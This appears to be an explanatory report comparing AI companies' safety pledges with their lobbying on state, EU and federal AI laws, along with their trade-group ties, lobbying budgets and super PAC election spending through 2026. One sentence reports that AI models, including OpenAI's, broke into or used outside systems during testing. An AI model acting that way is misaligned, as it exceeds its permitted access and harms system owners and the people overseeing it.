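In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill on September 29. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

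The first reason suggests that the bill covered too few models, and the second that it covered too many uses. A law based on the risks of each use could in principle address both objections, but it would not help much against a general-purpose model that becomes dangerous in uses nobody planned for.

Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". The message doesn't show that OpenAI's case persuaded him, although companies may have influenced him in other ways.

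Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models, and their work informed SB 53.

### Where opposition conflicted with a pledge

The case for a conflict is strongest on safety protocols and testing. Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised both but opposed a bill that would have made them mandatory. Meta's objection that the standards didn't exist is particularly hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul a month earlier to set its own risk thresholds and publish a framework without waiting for official standards. In Meta's defense, the bill's June text demanded "reasonable assurance", which was more than Meta had promised, and Meta had until February 2025 to publish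 its framework.

OpenAI's conflict on these clauses is narrower. It had never promised to accept enforcement by a state, and it said it wanted federal regulation. But it opposed the one bill close to passing that would have made its promises binding, and offered no federal bill with the same duties. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation replaced them, yet Kwon cited them in arguing against SB 1047.

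The conflict between the Seoul promise and opposition to SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models depends on who decides which models are too dangerous. The promise covered open-weight models, so Meta could not consistently claim a right to release a model that failed its own test, though it could object to a court applying a different test without contradicting the promise.

The companies had also promised to protect their model weights. None of the reported objections from their letters was about protecting weights, so any conflict with that promise comes only from their opposition to the bill as a whole.

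Anthropic's request for 15 days to report incidents did not contradict its promise to share information about risks, because that promise had no deadline. Its objections to the audit rules and customer checks also broke no promise, because it had not pledged to accept either. Of the developers that asked for changes, Anthropic had the smallest gap between its pledges and its lobbying. It accepted a legal duty to publish and follow a protocol, and most of its objections concerned clauses that went beyond its commitments. Musk's support for the bill was consistent with xAI's signature on the Seoul commitments.

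No company had promised to build a shutdown capability or protect whistleblowers in the way the bill required, so companies that opposed those clauses broke no pledge. LAist reported that the long letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft barely mentioned whistleblowers, and that OpenAI answered questions by pointing to its own policy, which it said protects employees' right to raise concerns with government agencies.

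The companies had not agreed to penalties either. A developer that kept its promises would have been less likely to face them, since a court could count a good protocol in its favor. But a developer that followed its own framework exactly could still have lost in court if a judge found the framework too weak, so it could oppose the penalties without intending to break its word.

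## Company positions on other AI laws, from the EU AI Act to 2026

Before they opposed California's SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied in Brussels against strict rules for general-purpose models. None of them publicly backed California's next safety bill before it passed in 2025. OpenAI changed course in 2026, when it endorsed an Illinois law that requires outside audits and then called for mandatory national rules. Anthropic has generally supported these laws earlier than its rivals, though it has criticized some bills.

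### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them and to publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

While lawmakers were drafting the EU AI Act, some AI companies argued that strict duties should fall on the products people build with a model rather than on the model. In a September 2022 white paper, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, even though people could use it in high-risk ways. Time magazine published the paper the following June. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and grades developers on safety, records that OpenAI made a similar argument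 about models such as GPT-4 in 2023. Google DeepMind also wanted regulation to target downstream applications. Meta opposed strict duties for general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open-source ones. The institute lists no position for Anthropic or xAI.

If a hospital bought a triage tool that a software firm had built on GPT-4, the companies' approach would require the software firm to show that the tool was safe. OpenAI would have few duties unless it had adapted the model for that use. This division makes sense for medical errors but works badly for a model that can help someone make a weapon, because that danger exists before anyone builds a product. OpenAI, Google and Meta accepted this in July 2023, when they promised the White House to test their most powerful models for such dangers. OpenAI wrote its white paper ten months earlier, so the paper can't have contradicted the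 pledge, but any lobbying along the same lines after July 2023 is harder to reconcile with it.

The institute's summaries need some care. The institute says OpenAI objected to SB 1047's third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but the company's letter to Senator Wiener did not raise those objections.

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories have to write safety frameworks and model cards (documents describing a model and its tests) but don't have to publish them in full, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* in the newsletter Transformer.

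Signing the code is weak evidence that a company wanted the law. The Act's general-purpose rules were due to take effect in August 2025 whether or not a developer signed, and signing offered a simpler way to prove compliance. Meta's refusal to sign is consistent with its earlier opposition, but it still has to obey the Act.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

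The bill asked much less of developers than SB 1047 had, and legislators weakened it further before they passed it. Transformer reported that they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and limited the bill's main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists other amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered) and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. It also lists an amendment that lets developers keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view, though the state still receives confidential summaries.

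Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, while the California legislature was still considering it. Anthropic was the only AI developer the Assembly committee listed as a supporter.

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that national bodies could carry out tests that "a state simply cannot do", including some that require sensitive information and national security expertise.

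Lehane's remedy went well beyond preventing duplication, which is a reasonable concern. A developer could have satisfied California by signing the EU code, even though the code lets it withhold parts of a safety framework that SB 53 would make public. California would also have accepted the signature as proof of compliance, whether or not the developer then followed the code. Lawmakers adopted a narrower version. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws all let developers comply through a designated federal standard if it is substantially equivalent.

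Lehane's letter doesn't mention SB 53, which may be why the Future of Life Institute recorded "no public stance" for OpenAI. After Newsom signed the bill, the company said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had not endorsed it. A year later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That fairly describes the company's view once the bill was law, but in August 2025, when support could have helped the bill pass, OpenAI was asking for a way to avoid rules of this kind.

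Meta also waited. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a spokesperson calling the new law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. Google and xAI took no documented position of their own, although a trade group that represents Google opposed the bill. The lack of public statements may be misleading, because Transformer heard that companies were making most of their objections privately in Wiener's office, where they complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

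### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and most of its text now closely matches SB 53.

The bill that New York legislators first passed was stronger. It included third-party audits, which the state dropped after industry opposition, according to a Transformer report reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York kept a single audit for companies when they first become large enough to qualify. Dougherty's claim is probably wrong, since MultiState, a legislative tracking firm, found in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the audit requirement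 had not survived in either earlier state law.

Developers mostly stayed out of the public debate over RAISE. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta and Google as opposing the bill through industry groups, and gives no position for OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic took no formal position, but its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, publicly criticized the bill in 2025 as too broad. His criticism resembles the company's complaint about "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Anthropic was more willing than its rivals to accept a state law, but in 2025 it still preferred a law that required developers to disclose their own rules over one that set the rules.

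OpenAI's support for RAISE, like its support for SB 53, is easier to document after the fact. In April 2026 a spokesperson said the company had worked with lawmakers in both states, and Lehane claimed in the same September post that it had supported RAISE.

### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree over liability in Illinois

The clearest public split between OpenAI and Anthropic came in April 2026, over Illinois bill SB 3444. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and protected them from liability for certain catastrophes that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

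Munis (2026) explained in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the shield covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion. It applied even if a model had helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill had no way to enforce the safety plan.

SB 3444 could have given AI developers more protection from lawsuits in a larger disaster than in a smaller one. For example, an attacker might use a model to make a chemical weapon after its developer carelessly skipped a standard test. If the attack killed 60 people, their families could sue the developer for negligence. If it killed 150, the bill would have blocked that claim unless the families could prove intent or recklessness.

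The shield would also have covered more models than SB 1047's duties. A model qualified if training it took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. SB 1047 required both, so a developer whose model passed 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million to train could have avoided that bill's duties and still been protected under SB 3444.

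OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

The legal experts Munis interviewed sided with Anthropic. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that for highly dangerous activities, a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". SB 3444 asked developers for little more than a document. A defender of the bill could say that the threat of unlimited damages might keep useful models off the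 market, but that would be an argument for a cap on damages or for compulsory insurance.

In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and had been "silent" on the shield, which some people took as an endorsement. OpenAI may have cared mainly about aligning state laws, but it endorsed the bill without publicly objecting to the shield, which was the bill's most important legal effect. Niedermeyer gave this explanation only after heavy criticism, including a remark by Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI that the bill was a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

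### The Illinois audit law

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the framework.

In April, Anthropic backed SB 3261, the bill that later became SB 315. As Munis described it then, SB 3261 would also have made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. According to MultiState, only the attorney general can sue under the final law.

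OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May, the same week it disavowed the liability shield. MultiState wrote that a key voice in the debate, evidently OpenAI, had had "a sudden change of heart". There were signs of the change in April, when Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel".

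This endorsement is good evidence that OpenAI's lobbying changed, because it came before either chamber had finished with the bill and when the text already included audits. On May 20 the trade group TechNet was still telling legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill then passed the House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate.

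A developer must report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to MultiState and the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Dougherty gives January 2028 as the effective date for the whole law, but that appears to be the date for the audits alone.

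NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that audits only confirm whether companies comply with "their own standards". Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could do everything in its framework and still release a risky model. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that the risk itself was unreasonable. In Illinois, OpenAI therefore accepted an audit requirement like the one in SB 1047 without having to accept an outside judgment about which models are too dangerous.

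The public record of company positions on the two Illinois bills mostly covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI have no documented position of their own on either bill.

### Federal preemption in 2025 and 2026

Federal preemption would block or override state AI laws. It doesn't by itself require anything of developers, so its effect on safety depends on what federal rules, if any, replace the state laws.

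In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation". States were then considering at least 781 AI bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Meta also advocated preemption that year, while Google called for federal leadership on AI and warned that state rules could hinder innovation.

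Anthropic opposed preemption in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that states should keep the authority to set transparency and safety standards. But when the company endorsed SB 53 that September, it wrote that "frontier AI safety is best addressed at the federal level". The Future of Life Institute treats this as a departure from Anthropic's earlier position, but it looks more like a change of emphasis. Anthropic had already told Newsom in August 2024 that federal rules might in theory be best, and a company can prefer a federal law while opposing a ban on state laws that doesn't replace them.

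OpenAI could be criticized for making its request with no replacement in mind. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in 2025 that the company had "literally never laid out a set of coherent principles" for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was to reduce the number of bills.

OpenAI published a set of principles for federal AI legislation on June 2, 2026, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined line by line. Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would turn the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempt the states. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. OpenAI also proposed liability for severe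 harms with no blanket safe harbor, but it stated this only as a single principle, without the details a court would need.

The institute worries mainly that Congress could preempt state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control over a model. If preemption took effect in January 2027 and the federal tests were ready in January 2029, for example, developers would face neither state laws nor federal tests for two years, and Illinois would never hold its first audits. OpenAI could largely answer this objection by proposing that state laws stay in force until the federal tests are working.

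Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published one that proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests. Both companies had promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. Anthropic's proposal would let the government stop such a release, while OpenAI's would leave the final decision with the developer.

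While it waited for Congress, OpenAI encouraged states to pass similar laws, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Gizmodo, citing Politico, described it as lobbying state by state to make the patchwork as favorable as possible. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane named safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the elements states should share. He warned states against "policy creep" beyond that list and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

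Lehane also called a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the bill's sponsors consider the draft a starting point and that its prospects are uncertain, partly because preemption is contentious.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI said that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". It asked Congress to require testing, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports from the few companies building the most capable systems. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the announcement to several incidents in which AI models, including OpenAI's, had broken into or used outside systems during testing. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices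 that day to urge members to pass safety legislation, according to a Punchbowl News report cited by IAPP.

Lehane's tone toward the states had changed since July. He wrote that until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", and that aligning their laws did not mean "freezing requirements in place". He didn't repeat the request for preemption, but he recommended the June blueprint, which includes that request.

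OpenAI endorsed four California bills in the same post. SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent organizations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The other two cover chatbot safety for children and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had already written to Newsom on August 28 to support the children's bill, in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

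Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that day. Anthropic had endorsed both in August, while OpenAI announced its support only hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The legislature had already passed both bills by then, so OpenAI could only encourage Newsom to sign them, not affect their text. Its support for SB 315 in May involved more risk. As CIO Dive describes them, the two California laws create a system for assessing AI but don't appear to require frontier developers to use it.

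Support for SB 813 in 2025 would have meant something very different from support in 2026, because the bill changed a great deal before it was enacted. In 2025 it would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). By July 2026 it proposed a new state commission to write standards for auditors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version gives the job of designating assessors to an existing agency.

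OpenAI said it had reconsidered some of the bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". That is plausible, but the same incidents also made regulation more likely and gave the company a reason to help write it. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House accord, which mentions legislation only as a future possibility. Signing was consistent with OpenAI's call for binding rules, since Lehane had said industry standards should complement them, but the accord's wording is much weaker than his.

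### What changed and what didn't

OpenAI and Anthropic have both preferred federal rules and have disagreed mainly about what states should do in the meantime. Both have also accepted disclosure duties more readily than liability. None of the frontier safety laws they now support makes a developer pay for the full damage of a catastrophe, and the fines under SB 53 and SB 315 are small for companies of their size. In July 2026, OpenAI's Lehane still wanted regulation to prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Anthropic has been more open to liability. It proposed in 2024 that a developer should share liability if a poor safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe, and it opposed the Illinois liability shield outright.

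OpenAI's biggest change has been to accept state laws and audits. In August 2025 it wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed another framework. Nine months later it endorsed annual audits in Illinois.

Anthropic has changed at least as much on enforcement. In 2024 it objected to letting California seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and had concerns about the state's role in audits. By June 2026 it was proposing that the federal government be able to stop a release, and a month later Illinois enacted audit requirements that Anthropic had supported. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic trusts a federal agency with this power more than a state, but its models had also become far more capable.

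The table shows the companies' positions on each measure. A dash means that a company has no documented position of its own.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | — | Sought weaker duties (2022–23) | Sought weaker duties (by 2023) | Sought weaker duties (2022–23) | — |
| California SB 1047 | Sought changes (July 2024); cautiously favorable (Aug 2024) | Opposed (Aug 2024) | Opposed (June 2024) | Opposed (June 2024) | Musk supported it (Aug 2024) |
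| EU code of practice | Signed (2025) | Signed (2025) | Signed (2025) | Refused (2025) | Signed safety chapter only (2025) |
| California SB 53 | Supported (Sept 2025) | Sought alternative compliance route (Aug 2025); welcomed law (Sept 2025) | Opposed through a trade group (2025) | Welcomed law (Sept 2025) | — |
| New York RAISE Act | Clark criticized it (2025) | Claimed past support (Sept 2026) | Opposed through a trade group (2025) | Opposed through trade groups (2025) | — |
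| Federal preemption | Opposed (2025) | Supported (March 2025, June 2026) | Favored federal leadership (2025) | Supported (2025) | — |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Opposed (April 2026) | Supported (April 2026); disavowed liability shield (May 2026) | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | Supported (from April 2026, as SB 3261) | Supported (May 2026) | — | — | — |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Supported (Aug 2026) | Supported (Sept 2026) | — | — | — |

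## Trade groups, lobbying budgets and election money in AI

AI developers also influence policy through groups they don't fully control. They pay dues to trade associations, and since 2025 some developers, along with executives and investors, have funded political groups that spend heavily on elections. The public records of this activity mostly contain names, sums and topics, so it is hard to tell from them what a particular company wanted from the money.

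### Associations that speak when companies don't

Several technology associations opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, including TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress. CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and Chamber of Progress's corporate funders include Google and Amazon. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched in December 2023 to promote open AI development, also opposed the bill. Google and Meta had already objected under their own names, so lawmakers learned little new about either company from the associations' letters.

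Trade groups matter more as evidence on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because Google's only documented opposition to those bills came through them. Taken alone, the letters Google signed might suggest that the company had stopped resisting state safety laws, since they show opposition to SB 1047 and nothing afterward. The public record doesn't show whether Google agreed with the trade groups or left the subject to other members.

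An association can also oppose a measure that a leading developer supports. TechNet, for example, opposed the Illinois audits that OpenAI endorsed, so any developer that backed the audits while paying TechNet dues was also helping to fund the opposition to them.

Some trade group memberships are almost no evidence of a company's position on AI safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House on data centers in 2025, according to *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026). Meta, Microsoft and Google belong to the newer AI Infrastructure Coalition, alongside Andreessen Horowitz and ExxonMobil. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed sharply over liability in Illinois, but both need electricity and building permits. A Relationship Score for AI safety, built like InfluenceMap's climate measure,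 would have to leave such groups out or give them very little weight.

The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any other organization. Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55. Many of the companies paying for the Chamber's AI lobbying use AI but don't develop it.

### What the developers spend on federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government report their spending to Congress every quarter. Meta spends more than any other AI developer. It reported $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.8 million in the second (Axios, 2025), then $5.8 million in the third and $6.5 million in the fourth (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026). Its total for the year was $26.1 million.

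Anthropic and OpenAI spend far less, but their lobbying budgets are growing quickly. Both set spending records in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that by the middle of the year, Anthropic had already spent more than in all of 2025.

The table gives quarterly spending in millions of dollars. The remaining figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, Ashley Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). All four articles use the companies' own filings. A dash means these sources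 give no figure.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 (Q1), 5.8 (Q2), 5.8 (Q3), 6.5 (Q4) | 6.0 (Q2), 5.9 (Q3) |
| Google | 3.2 (Q2), 3.6 (Q3) | 3.6 (Q2) |
| Microsoft | 2.0 (Q3) | 2.7 (Q2) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (Q3), 1.1 (Q4) | 1.6 (Q1), nearly 2.0 (Q2), 2.1 (Q3) |
| OpenAI | — | 1.0 (Q1), 1.2 (Q2), 1.5 (Q3) |

These totals cover everything a company lobbies on. Meta's lobbyists also work on children's online safety, misinformation, digital trade and radio spectrum, so its $26.1 million is not an AI lobbying budget. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are closer to AI lobbying budgets, but they still include spending on subjects such as export controls and copyright, which have little to do with the companies' safety commitments.

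Published totals for lobbying spending can also disagree. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier. The amounts in the three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two use the one in the lobbying disclosure law.

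Nvidia's figure is hard to compare closely with the others because the tax definition can also include state lobbying. But the difference in definitions doesn't explain the extra $1.7 million, since the filed amounts add up to the same total whichever definition each company used. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. If so, it probably counted some money twice, because a company's own total normally includes what it pays those firms.

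Other researchers measure lobbying differently. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, from clients of every kind. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Including the associations captures indirect lobbying, but it doesn't show how much of an association's spending comes from each member. Issue One (2026) also found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter.

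Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyists by searching federal disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centers and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, 26% of the federal total, had worked on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. The count misses lobbyists who wrote only "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centers, and it includes some who worked on AI only as a minor part of their job.

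### Sums and topics without a side

As with climate lobbying, none of these counts shows which side a company took. A filer picks a broad issue area, such as taxes or defense, from a list and describes the subject in its own words. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point about the latest filings and adds that spending doesn't show whether the lobbying worked.

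In its lobbying filing for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, chip export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and a bill to make data center companies bear electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI listed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Both companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would share information about risks with other AI companies. OpenAI might have been seeking the legal protection it needed to keep that promise, or it might have wanted a broader exemption, and the filing wouldn't show which.

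Two developers could file identical disclosures, each reporting $2 million of lobbying on "AI safety standards", even if one wants Congress to require annual audits and the other wants audits removed from the draft bill. In InfluenceMap's terms, the disclosures are evidence of engagement intensity but contribute nothing to an Organization Score.

Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and it has supported more binding safety laws than any other frontier developer. This is evidence against the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO also notes that the companies' positions vary.

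Leippold and colleagues dealt with the same gap in climate filings by looking at which party a company's executives gave money to. This works fairly well for climate, where the parties are far apart, but it would work badly for AI because the two largest AI election networks each fund candidates from both parties.

### The groups that spend on elections

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

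The network has a main super PAC, an arm for Democrats called Think Big, an arm for Republicans called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI, which can run policy ads without disclosing its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network announced it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but that its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million. Money raised by the affiliates and donations promised but not yet paid could account for some of the difference.

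Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the firm they founded, Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network a total of $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Other donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, although Conway distanced himself from the network in October 2026.

Public First, a rival network launched a few months after Leading the Future, supports stronger safeguards and opposes federal preemption. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February 2026, saying it wanted to maintain "meaningful safeguards", protect children, keep critical technology from America's adversaries and require transparency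 from the most advanced developers.

News reports disagree about what Anthropic funded. Reuters calls Public First Action a political action committee. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the recipient as a nonprofit associated with Public First and says Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Sledge's account is more specific and cites Anthropic's announcement, so it is probably the better one. But the restriction may have less effect than it appears to. If the group had planned to spend $20 million of unrestricted money on policy work, a restricted gift of $20 million could cover that work and free the same amount for campaigns.

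Meta set up its own committees to spend on state elections. In August 2025 it announced one for California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and the next month a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project. It said it would put tens of millions of dollars into them to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. The committees' spending is easier to attribute because the money comes from Meta, but tallies of congressional spending don't include what they spend on state races.

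### The 2026 races

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, gives higher combined spending, with at least $54 million from Leading the Future and, by the group's own count, more than $63 million from Public First. Bloomberg's totals appear to cover more than congressional races, since the report also describes the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

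The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

By the general election, both networks had largely withdrawn from close races. Sledge found in late October that contested general election races had received only 5% of the networks' direct spending. He attributed the withdrawal to public anger over data centers and the threat to jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

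Its largest spending in a competitive race went to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her. Bloomberg reports more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

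American Mission supported two other Republicans who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Lori Buckhout in North Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Think Big supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who kept his seat.

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. In North Carolina it spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, win her primary. Several Republicans it supported lost.

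Bloomberg counted 41 winners among Leading the Future's 48 candidates (85%), with two races still uncalled, and 10 among Public First's 17 (59%). The higher rate doesn't show that Leading the Future had more influence, because candidates in safe seats would have won without its help. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 called by the morning after the election. This is a better test of the super PACs' influence, although it combines two industries and the crypto groups spent more.

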